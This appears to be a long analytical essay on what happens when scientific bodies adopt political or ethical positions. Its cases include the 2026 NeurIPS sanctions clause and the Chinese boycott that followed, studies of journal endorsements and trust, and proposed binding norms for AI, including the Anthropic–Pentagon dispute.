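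NeurIPS may have had more choice than it implied. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask the government's permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. The reversal let the IEEE's journals go on reviewing and copy-editing work from countries such as Iran and Cuba. It concerned authors in those countries, not SDNs, so it does not prove that NeurIPS could lawfully review an SDN's paper. But it shows that OFAC can change its position on what counts as a forbidden service. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least reveal whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

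### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

The IEEE faced a similar dispute in 2019. That May, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE then told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers, because reviewers see technical work before publication, which the IEEE feared might count as exporting technology. Huawei's researchers could still submit papers and remain members.

Chinese academics protested strongly, and the CCF suspended its cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. The IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the export rules did not require it.

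The IEEE's restriction was milder than the NeurIPS clause seemed to be, since being unable to review harms a researcher far less than being unable to publish. The IEEE also needed the government to settle a real legal question, whereas NeurIPS could correct its error alone because the law had never required the wider ban. Anyone at the foundation who remembered the IEEE dispute of 2019 could have predicted how the CCF would respond to a clause that appeared to exclude Huawei altogether.

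### What happened after the apology

The Wire China reported on 19 April that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements, and it is not publicly known to have changed its position since. A former NeurIPS area chair in China told the magazine that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in several countries and wanted different things.

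The CCF seems not to have carried out its threat. *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, an undated list of CCF-recommended conferences from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows NeurIPS in the top rank with its 2026 deadline. This is only indirect evidence, but it fits the CCF's original demand, because the CCF had threatened to remove NeurIPS only if it did not correct the rule, and NeurIPS corrected it.

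It is harder to establish whether fewer Chinese researchers took part in the December conference. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. Sokolov and Kogan (2026) report in *NeurIPS 2026* that the 2026 main track has 7,896 papers, about 49 percent more than the year before. The boycott did not shrink the conference, but the total does not show how many papers came from China, and organisers can make up for fewer submissions from one country by accepting more from others.

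Chinese researchers still take part in NeurIPS. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. He would be the first serving scholar at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give one in the main programme, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

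The CCF had lowered the rank of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), yet Chinese researchers submitted more papers to its 2026 meeting than any other group, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending. The submissions suggest that many researchers will choose a famous conference over the preferences of their own society, although a lower rank is a weaker deterrent than a boycott during a national quarrel.

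### A legal rule that looked political

NeurIPS presented the clause as a legal requirement that expressed no opinion about China or Huawei. The CCF accused it of politicising academic exchange, and CAST wrote of "political hegemony". The language was overheated, but the complaint was reasonable. Under the clause, NeurIPS would have rejected a Huawei paper on forecasting floods because of the authors' employer, but accepted an unlisted company's paper on tracking people. Nothing in the science explained the difference, so researchers who saw it naturally looked for an explanation in US politics.

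The foundation's defence is sound for the part of the rule that the law requires. A California non-profit cannot legally ignore sanctions, and its officers could face heavy fines if they did. CAST's accusation of "political sycophancy" against NeurIPS is unfair on this point.

But a conference that follows a government's list also binds itself to that government's future decisions. The APA had the same problem in 2005, when its ban on torture depended on the US government's definition. If the Treasury moved Huawei to the SDN list, NeurIPS would have to reject Huawei's papers without making any decision of its own. Tan welcomed the correction but still objected to a world in which academic publishing is "subject to unilateral U.S. control". Some critics want the foundation to move abroad, which Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called the "natural solution to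 a lot of problems". Moving would be slow, and the foundation would then have to follow the new country's sanctions.

### Who could punish whom

Chinese bodies got most of what they wanted from NeurIPS within two days of the CCF's statement, whereas the psychologists who opposed their association's interrogation policy needed ten years to reverse it. The Chinese bodies had no vote at the conference, but they could withhold things it needs, including papers, reviewers and travel money. Companies also supply money, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* noted that ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor in 2025. Most Chinese teams could also join a boycott without consulting American colleagues. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* found that only 141 of the 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors from institutions in both countries.

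Other societies depend on Chinese authors just as heavily. Scott Delman of ACM told The Wire China that 40 percent of the 40,000 articles the society published in 2025 had a corresponding author based in China, double the level of 2020.

The pressure probably hastened the apology, which came only hours after CAST's statement, but it may not have caused it. The clause went beyond what the law required, researchers outside China were also complaining, and the foundation would have had to correct the clause once someone asked the lawyers.

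Much of the harm from the boycott fell on Chinese researchers. NeurIPS lost some papers and reviewers, but a young scientist in China lost a travel grant and the credit for a paper that might have taken a year. CAST kept those penalties in place after NeurIPS had corrected the rule. By then they were doing little to change the rule, but they still served the aim of strengthening Chinese AI conferences. National bodies including CAST were asking the organisers of these conferences how to become more competitive, and *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* noted that sending papers to them could increase the country's influence in science. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that researchers could not always tie their destiny "to rules formulated by others".

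### How much a drafting error can prove

The dispute arguably supports few conclusions. Nobody at NeurIPS had decided that Huawei should be excluded, and nobody defended the wider ban, so the ban's quick withdrawal does not show that a conference would abandon a rule it believed in. The clause was also unusually easy to resent because it followed one government's lists and applied regardless of a paper's subject. A ban on some kind of dangerous research that applied equally to authors in Beijing and California might well have Chinese supporters.

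The outcome fits this reading. NeurIPS gave up the part of the rule it had never wanted and kept the part it thought the law required, even though CAST's penalties continued. A boycott is damaging, but breaking US sanctions would be worse. A conference equally determined to keep a moral rule might also accept a boycott, though it could not cite a law as the reason.

A norm adopted with good motives could still face the same methods. The CCF called for a boycott two days after the handbook appeared, before NeurIPS had explained what the handbook meant. If a conference banned research on identifying people in crowds by their faces, the rule would fall heavily on Megvii and SenseTime, which built their businesses on facial recognition. Chinese bodies could plausibly call the rule political even if its drafters had thought only about privacy, and they could withhold papers and reviewers as they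 did in March.

NeurIPS could have avoided some of this trouble. It already had organisers from Chinese institutions, who would probably have noticed quickly that the search tool included Huawei. Judging by its apology, the committee seems to have learned of the mistake only after the handbook was published.

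## What public statements cost a scientific body in trust and members

NeurIPS lost reviewers within days of publishing its rule on sanctioned institutions. Critics of political statements warn that scientific bodies risk similar losses whenever they take sides, because members who disagree will resign and the public will stop trusting scientists.

Most research on the effects of such public statements concerns journals that endorsed candidates for office. An American society with charitable status cannot make such endorsements without risking its tax exemption. There is much less evidence on bodies that state a scientific finding or set a rule for their own profession.

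### Nature endorses Joe Biden

In October 2020, the scientific journal Nature urged Americans to elect Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how people react when they learn of this, using an online experiment with 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, and saw a screenshot of the article. The other half read about Nature's new page design. Everyone then answered the same questions, and Zhang compared the answers of those who preferred Trump and those who preferred Biden.

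| Belief | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is impartial | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are impartial | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Biden would have handled COVID-19 better in 2020 | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |

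The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. If answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 20th, and a fall of 0.13 would move them to about the 45th. The effect on trust in scientists generally was about a sixth of the existing gap between Trump and Biden supporters.

Participants could also request articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had read about the page design asked for Nature's articles, compared with about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so some people were turning down health information they had good reason to want. However, the endorsement had no significant effect on whether participants believed a statement under Nature's name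 about the scientific consensus on climate change.

Nature's endorsement barely changed participants' views of the candidates. But they answered nine months after the election, when most had already made up their minds, and Zhang asked about the candidates' competence, not how participants would vote. The editorial might have persuaded a few more people in October 2020, and Nature's editors could reasonably think that even a small chance of changing a close election was worth losing some readers' trust. They endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, after Zhang published these results.

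Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that it had. This suggests that a body with a reputation for neutrality risks losing the most trust when it makes its first political statement.

Zhang showed how hearing of an endorsement can affect people, but many Trump voters presumably never heard of this one. Zhang also did not question the participants again later, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

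### Later studies

Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature"*, reanalysed Zhang's data. They confirmed the large fall in Trump supporters' trust in Nature but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists generally had fallen.

*Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 6,281 participants in total, on what journals published about the candidates in 2020 and 2024. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, some participants read a neutral description of a journal, while others read the same description with excerpts from its endorsement. Those who saw the excerpts trusted science less and thought it less impartial. In the 2020 experiments, they were also more inclined to believe conspiracy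 theories about COVID-19. Trust fell among conservatives and moderates but hardly changed among liberals, so an endorsement can upset people who did not already dislike the journal.

All these experiments concerned candidates. Arguing for a policy seems to reduce trust less. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, who found that scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. But Kotcher's team tested individual scientists, and people may react differently to a society that speaks for thousands.

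The 2017 March for Science was a borderline case. More than 100 scientific organisations endorsed it, including the American Psychological Association, and its organisers called it political but not partisan. Yet according to a study that Pielke quotes, conservatives thought worse of scientists afterwards and liberals thought better of them. The public may have judged the march by the people who came. Only one of 110 scientists surveyed at three of the marches identified as a Republican.

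Staying silent would not necessarily gain conservatives' trust. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam asked 7,800 Americans about 35 scientific fields. CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests* reports that conservatives were sceptical even of fields that contribute to economic growth, which they usually value. Researchers in those fields have rarely endorsed a candidate as a group.

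### The physicists' climate statement

The American Physical Society is a good case for testing whether members leave, because it publishes a membership count every year. In November 2007 its council adopted a statement on climate change, reprinted in Physics Today's *APS clarifies its statement on climate change* (2010). The council wrote, "The evidence is incontrovertible: Global warming is occurring." It also called for cuts in emissions "beginning now" and urged governments, universities and the society's members to support policies to achieve them. The statement therefore combined a scientific finding with a political recommendation, and members could object to either.

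In 2009 Robert Austin, a member of the American Physical Society's council, moved to replace its climate change statement with one that doubted climate models, and 160 physicists, about one in 300 members, asked the society to change its position. The council refused to replace the statement but agreed to add a commentary, and invited comments on a draft. According to APS News' *Council Passes Addendum to Climate Change Statement* (2010), 46,034 members received the email and 1,767 replied, 55 percent of them favourably and 26 percent unfavourably. The unfavourable replies came from about 460 people, or 1 percent of the membership, some of whom may have preferred the original to the softer commentary. The council passed a revised version by 31 votes to 2, conceding in it that scientists rarely use the word "incontrovertible".

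Austin wanted members to have a say before the council adopted such statements. James Brasseur, another councillor, told the society's newspaper that he was "totally against" polling the members, because a majority might adopt something scientifically unsound. His objection is strong when a statement reports a finding, since a vote cannot settle whether the planet is warming, but much weaker when it recommends a policy, since knowing physics is not enough to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions.

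Harold Lewis, an emeritus professor in California, resigned from the American Physical Society (APS) in October 2010 after 67 years as a member. Physics World's *APS responds to climate-change accusations* recounts that he called global warming a "scam" and accused the society of being motivated by money. The society replied that very few of its members worked on climate. Lewis had also petitioned for a new group on the physics of climate. The society was setting it up when he resigned, so he gave up his place in the debate he had asked for.

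In September 2011 Ivar Giaever, who had shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics, resigned over the same statement. A spokeswoman said that members were not "resigning in droves", according to AFP's *Nobel physicist quits US group over climate stance* (2011). The society's annual counts support her:

| Annual count | Members | Events since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46,293 | |
| 2008 | 46,269 | Council adopts the climate statement |
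| 2009 | 47,189 | |
| 2010 | 47,947 | 160 physicists ask for a different statement |
| 2011 | 48,263 | Council adds the commentary; Lewis resigns |
| 2012 | 50,055 | Giaever resigns |

Lewis and Giaever were two of about 48,000 members. But the totals make the society's growth look a little better than it was, because most of the early growth came from students, whose first year was often free. The society counted 10,838 students in APS News' *APS Membership Sets a New Record in 2007* and 12,143 two years later. Without students, membership fell from 35,455 to 35,046, or about 1 percent.

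The statement might explain some of that loss, but there are more ordinary explanations. Many physicists were reaching retirement, and APS News' *APS Member Count Tops 48,000* also attributed a later fall in regular members to the economy. The 2012 count showed the first rise in regular members in a decade, so the stagnation had begun long before the climate statement. It ended a few months after Giaever's much-publicised resignation. The counts do not record why anyone left, and new recruits can offset resignations in protest, but the statement seems unlikely to have driven away more than a very small share of members.

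The two resignations attracted far more attention than their number would suggest. Fox News confused Lewis with the society's president, Curtis Callan, and reported that Callan had resigned. No published study appears to have measured whether the statement made the public trust physicists less.

### Losing the chance to advise

Taking a political position can also make a scientific body's later advice less credible. Frank Press, president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, told Pielke in 2006 why the academy had never studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. About 60 percent of its members had signed a petition against the programme, so Press believed politicians would dismiss any report from the academy, however balanced the panel.

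The academy had taken no position, so by this reasoning a society can lose credibility through what its members do in their own names. Press may have been too cautious, because the programme's managers took the American Physical Society's study of directed-energy weapons seriously even though thousands of scientists and engineers had also pledged to refuse the programme's money.

### The Royal Society and Elon Musk

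The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, lost fellows because it declined to act against Elon Musk, whom it had elected in 2018 for his work on rockets and electric cars. In August 2024, 74 of its roughly 1,800 fellows asked it to consider whether he should remain one. In *Musk is the opposite of what a top scientist should be*, the neuropsychologist Dorothy Bishop told To Vima that the turning point for her came when he used X, his social media platform, to spread disinformation during that summer's racial unrest in Britain. The society's lawyers advised that he had not broken its code of conduct, and Bishop resigned.

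*Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that a second fellow had resigned by the following March. Musk was by then leading deep cuts to US research funding for the Trump administration, and almost 3,500 scientists had signed an open letter of protest. More than 150 fellows met to discuss him but reached no conclusion. The Royal Society's president, Adrian Smith, then told fellows that the council would not start disciplinary proceedings. *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship* (Times Higher Education, 2025) quotes him as writing that judging fellows' views and actions, especially political ones, "could do more harm than good".

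The numbers are too small for a meaningful comparison, although two resignations out of 1,800 is a far larger share than two out of 48,000. Resignations probably also understate the anger among fellows, because scientists who spent decades earning the honour will not give it up lightly. Expelling Musk might have prompted other fellows to leave, and it might have led to a lawsuit. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* pointed out that he could have claimed discrimination on the grounds of his political beliefs.

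The experiments on endorsements make Smith's worry about politics plausible, but nobody has tested how the public reacts when an academy disciplines a fellow. Stephen Curry, who wrote the open letter, conceded in *A year of inaction* (Occam's Typewriter, 2026) that Musk's activities were partly political, but argued that the main issue was his breaches of the society's code. Under the code, fellows must not bring the society into disrepute, even when they act in another capacity, and the society can suspend them permanently. Curry's argument is strongest on misinformation, where a scientific academy has its own standards to apply. It is weaker on the cuts to research and foreign aid, which Musk made on behalf of an elected government. An academy that expelled him for the cuts would find it very hard to explain why its judgement was not political.

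Still, the society had written the code itself, so it could not avoid the question by staying out of politics. Smith's successor, Paul Nurse, wrote to Musk, suggested that he might wish to resign, and got no real answer. *The Musk-shaped holes in the Anniversary Day Address* (Curry, 2026) reports that Nurse promised a revised code covering both scientific conduct and personal behaviour in a recent address, more than two years after the 74 fellows had complained.

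### Rules for one's own profession

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the public trusts a profession less when it forbids its members to do something. Studies of endorsements are a poor guide, because a rule that keeps physicians out of executions is not advice on how to vote. The AMA even defends its rule as a way to protect patients' trust. Researchers could test the rule's effect cheaply by adapting Zhang's design. They could tell half the participants about the rule and the other half something neutral about the AMA, then compare trust in doctors among supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

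The evidence on members is also weak. Some psychologists left the American Psychological Association because they thought its policy on interrogations was too weak, and the NeurIPS boycott began over a ban the conference had not intended. Neither case shows how many members a society would lose over a moral rule it meant to enforce. The physicists' experience may make the risk look smaller than it is. Lewis and Giaever could have ignored the climate statement and kept both their membership and their work, but a member whose job depends on a forbidden practice would have to give up either the membership or the job.

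## Proposals for binding norms in AI, tested against the earlier cases

Some AI researchers now want rules under which their colleagues could lose funding or even jobs. Most of the proposals concern weapons and surveillance, and range from naming a funder on a paper to a veto over how anyone uses the research.

### What the proposals would require

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "institutional veto", a formal power to stop the transfer or deployment of research when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon. Surveillance of marginalised groups and breaches of international law would also be grounds for a veto. The veto would not restrict inquiry or publication. A scientist could still publish a method for tracking vehicles, but a university committee could stop its sale to a missile maker. The committee's decisions could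 be appealed.

They think this needs no new treaty, because existing institutions could each take a part:

- Universities would set up veto committees and revise their contracts.
- Funders would make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards.
- Conferences and repositories would require disclosure and enforce conditions on use.
- Professional communities would adopt binding public norms.

People from the affected communities would sit on the veto committees with as much power as the technical experts. This improves on the earlier cases, in which neither the detainees at Guantanamo nor the prisoners on death row had a vote in the bodies that decided what professionals could do to them.

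Sahoo and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of why voluntary restraint fails. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1 to maximise

β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

where *r̄* is the average restraint of its rivals. The β term is the gain from taking military money that rivals turn down, the γ term is the credit for behaving well, and the κ term is the cost of restraint. With the default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), everyone settles at γ/(2κ + β), or 0.15. If rivals raised their restraint above 0.375, an institution would do best to show none at all.

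The model then spreads responsibility over a chain of six actors, which leaves about 13 percent of it enforceable. Multiplying this share by the restraint of 0.15 shows that a full ethics review prevents about 2 percent of the harm. A veto set at 0.9 prevents 90 percent, but only because the equations assume that everyone obeys it. The model is therefore not evidence that a veto would work, though it gives a clear account of why institutions undercut one another.

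Sahoo and colleagues cite nuclear inspections, biomedical review boards and export controls as precedents. Governments back all three. An American university that ignores its biomedical review board can lose federal research money, whereas one that ignored a computing society would lose very little.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who both work at a US national laboratory, want researchers to take a leading role in arms control and work with diplomats on agreements between states. They illustrate what a treaty on military AI would lack with a 1987 treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for telling whether an AI system will behave dangerously. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed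 Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise argues that rules for AI weapons must rest on how the models actually behave. Both proposals resemble Pugwash's work on the test ban, and neither would bind a researcher who chose to build the weapons.

Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further, calling on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

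Licensing would be the most forceful option. It would need legislation, and the precedent in software is discouraging. The council that sets US engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013. Most programmers did not need a licence, so hardly anyone took the exam, and the council dropped it in 2019.

### The comparison with medicine

The usual model for a stricter code is medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave the best-known objection to it. At least 84 initiatives had by then published principles for AI, and many had arrived at something close to the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, a researcher at Oxford, pointed to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

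1. **Common aims.** Doctor and patient both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests. AI developers have no patient, and companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
2. **A professional history.** The AMA has revised its code since 1847, and abuses such as the Nazi experiments led to specific rules on research. AI developers come from many disciplines, and the ACM and IEEE codes are short and theoretical by comparison.
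3. **Ways to turn principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents for hard cases. A developer who reads that AI must be "fair" has to decide alone what fairness means.
4. **Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise.

Machine learning conferences have since supplied some of what was missing. Their ethics reviewers apply general principles to particular papers, and organisers have rejected hundreds of papers for breaking rules. But most people encounter AI in products that no conference has reviewed. The field also still largely lacks a common aim. For example, a company that sells a surveillance system has a customer whose interests differ from those of the people being watched.

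Mittelstadt's objection is strongest against broad principles. Developers would not need to agree on what fairness or dignity means to follow a rule against a specific act, such as training a large model before anyone has tested it for certain dangers.

The comparison also makes medicine's norms look slightly more effective than they are. Physicians have all four advantages on Mittelstadt's list, yet some helped with executions while state laws protected them. AI developers could gain the same advantages, and their rules could still be useless when a government wants the work done.

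### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute of this kind began early in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of four AI companies with Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused.

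On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a "supply-chain risk", which bars its products from his department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Former officials and technology leaders objected in a letter to Congress, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, that such designations exist to keep out foreign adversaries.

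Anthropic had no general objection to military work. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supported all lawful uses for national security apart from "the two narrow exceptions". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Amodei said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them. David Parnas made a similar argument about missile defence software in 1985, though he doubted that anyone could ever make that software trustworthy.

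Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 to 1 on 25 September. The majority thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in its continued use of Claude.

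Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it. No decision is publicly known, so the designation the court upheld still stands.

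### Who took a position, and who did not

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI had accepted contracts for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that OpenAI claimed to have won all the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more. Fortune, however, reported that OpenAI had seemingly agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

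The Pentagon found a substitute more quickly than it did in 2006, but in much the same way as when psychologists took over the interrogation work that psychiatrists had refused.

More than 330 people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own leaders to follow Anthropic's example, but OpenAI still signed its contract. Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees also filed a brief in the California case, in a personal capacity. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes their view that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting".

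*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) summarised the briefs that many others had filed by 23 March. Former military leaders, free speech groups, Catholic theologians and a union of government employees supported Anthropic. Microsoft, itself a large government contractor, asked for a pause. Four trade associations, including TechNet, warned of damage to the technology industry. A group of human rights organisations supported neither side and accused both of jointly committing war crimes in Iran.

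No computing society appears in that list. The ACM, the IEEE and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main learned society for AI, are not publicly known to have taken a position on the dispute. The list was not complete, and a society may have made a statement that went unnoticed. But the IEEE had told a court in 1975 that engineers must be able to put public safety first, and whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets is a question within the expertise of all three societies.

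The societies had reasons for caution, since many of their members work on defence and others work for the companies that took the contracts. They could still have filed a brief limited to the technical question, as the physicists' 1987 study of laser weapons was, and left the ethics of autonomous weapons to the court and the public.

An article in Communications of the ACM raises the question of how the ACM should apply its code to members who run companies as officers or technical leaders, and calls for "difficult and nuanced conversations". Those conversations would come before any rule, and the ACM has not announced a rule.

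### Three draft rules

The three rules below are invented, but each takes up something that researchers or campaigners have asked for.

| | Authors disclose military funding | Conference rejects papers on weapons that attack without human approval | Professional body expels members who help train a model without an agreed safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Every author | Authors of such papers | Members only |
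| Who detects a breach | Anyone who checks public grant records | Reviewers, if the authors mention the weapon | Colleagues willing to talk |
| What the penalty costs | A correction or a paper | A paper, until another venue accepts it | Membership |
| What the law allows | Very probably lawful | Probably lawful for one conference acting alone | Uncertain under antitrust law |
| Who would leave | Very few | Some defence researchers | The members it was written for |

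**Military funding.** NeurIPS already asks authors to disclose who funded their work, so requiring them to disclose military funding would be a small step. The difficulty is deciding what counts. Suppose a doctoral student has a small navy grant, while a researcher at Google has no military money but an employer with a Pentagon contract. If the rule covers just direct funding, only the student must disclose. If it also covers the employer's contracts, every paper from the large AI companies carries the same notice, and readers learn almost nothing from it. The conference could ask whether military money paid for the project. That question would be easy to answer, but it would miss some cases.

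Public records would expose some false answers but not secret programmes, and many governments publish much less about their grants than the United States does. Honest mistakes call for a correction, and rejecting a paper would be fair only for deliberate concealment.

The rule carries little antitrust risk, because everyone remains free to accept military funding. The most likely opponents are researchers who suspect that governments will misuse what authors disclose. After the sanctions dispute of March 2026, Chinese authors could reasonably worry that a public list of military-funded papers would help American officials decide whom to restrict next.

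Disclosure would not stop any military research, but AI researchers could hardly debate how much of their funding should come from the military without knowing how much already does. Physicists complained in the 1960s that they had never had that debate about their own funding.

**Autonomous weapons.** The wording of this rule matters a great deal. The Pentagon's directive on the subject, as the Congressional Research Service explains, distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

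- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.
- A human-supervised weapon picks its own targets, while an operator watches and can stop it.
- A fully autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

A rule that demands human approval of each shot would also exclude papers on supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which fire without approval. An example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than any crew could approve each shot. Many people who fear autonomous weapons would want the ship to have it. If the rule covered only fully autonomous weapons, an author could comply by describing the same software with a stop button.

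Authors could also avoid mentioning the weapon in their papers, so reviewers would mostly catch those who disclosed it. The existing NeurIPS rule on lethality has the same problem. The conference would have to exempt research on testing or limiting these weapons, or it might reject the work that Fujimoto and Benz are asking for.

US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June 2026 for rules that emphasise human judgment but largely endorse such weapons. US policy does not, however, oblige a private conference to publish papers on them. Free speech groups argued that Anthropic's choices about what Claude produces are protected expression, and a conference has a stronger claim to that protection because choosing papers is an editorial decision.

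The government could still retaliate by having federal agencies refuse to pay for researchers to attend NeurIPS, a method Chinese bodies used in March. It could not shut the conference out of military supply chains, because the conference sells the government nothing.

**Safety evaluations.** This rule is meant for the most dangerous work and would be by far the hardest to enforce. It would need a threshold, since a student who trains a small model on a laptop should not have to wait for an evaluation. It would also need to define "help", because hundreds of people may contribute to a large model, including some who only maintain the computers. Mittelstadt noted that it is usually impossible to trace a problem in an AI system to one person or decision.

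Training happens inside companies, and outsiders may not learn that a model exists until its release. A professional body would therefore depend on employees to report their colleagues, often in breach of confidentiality agreements and at the risk of their jobs.

The penalty is also far too small. If an engineer values membership at $2,000 and one breach in twenty is discovered, breaking the rule costs $100 on average. If refusing to work on the model brings a one in ten chance of losing a job that pays $300,000, refusing costs an average of $30,000 in the first year alone. Even if every breach were discovered, breaking the rule would cost only $2,000. Losing a certificate that employers required would be a larger penalty, as it might be for an anesthesiologist, but AI companies do not need certified engineers.

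Members who did not want to be bound could resign, as James Mitchell resigned from the APA. The body's strict rule would then cover hardly anyone who trained large models.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

An evaluation rule would also run into antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, four people with paid chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. According to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so made the subscriptions less valuable.

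Amodei had published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs treat these public statements as most of the evidence for an agreement. They object to what they call "collective restraint", but accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption.

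The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because four executives who praise an idea in public have not obviously agreed to do anything. If they succeed, the companies' best argument will be weaker than it sounds, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition was dangerous. The AI companies would have to avoid saying that competition in AI is itself the danger, although many supporters of a slowdown believe roughly that.

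A shared safety test is easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development. Engineering societies have long written technical standards that competitors follow, and a company that passed the test quickly could release its model without further delay. But the draft rule would forbid members to work on an untested model, and a court might see that as employees of rival companies agreeing to withhold their labour. A professional body would be wise to get legal advice before adopting the rule.

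Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for a waiver. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

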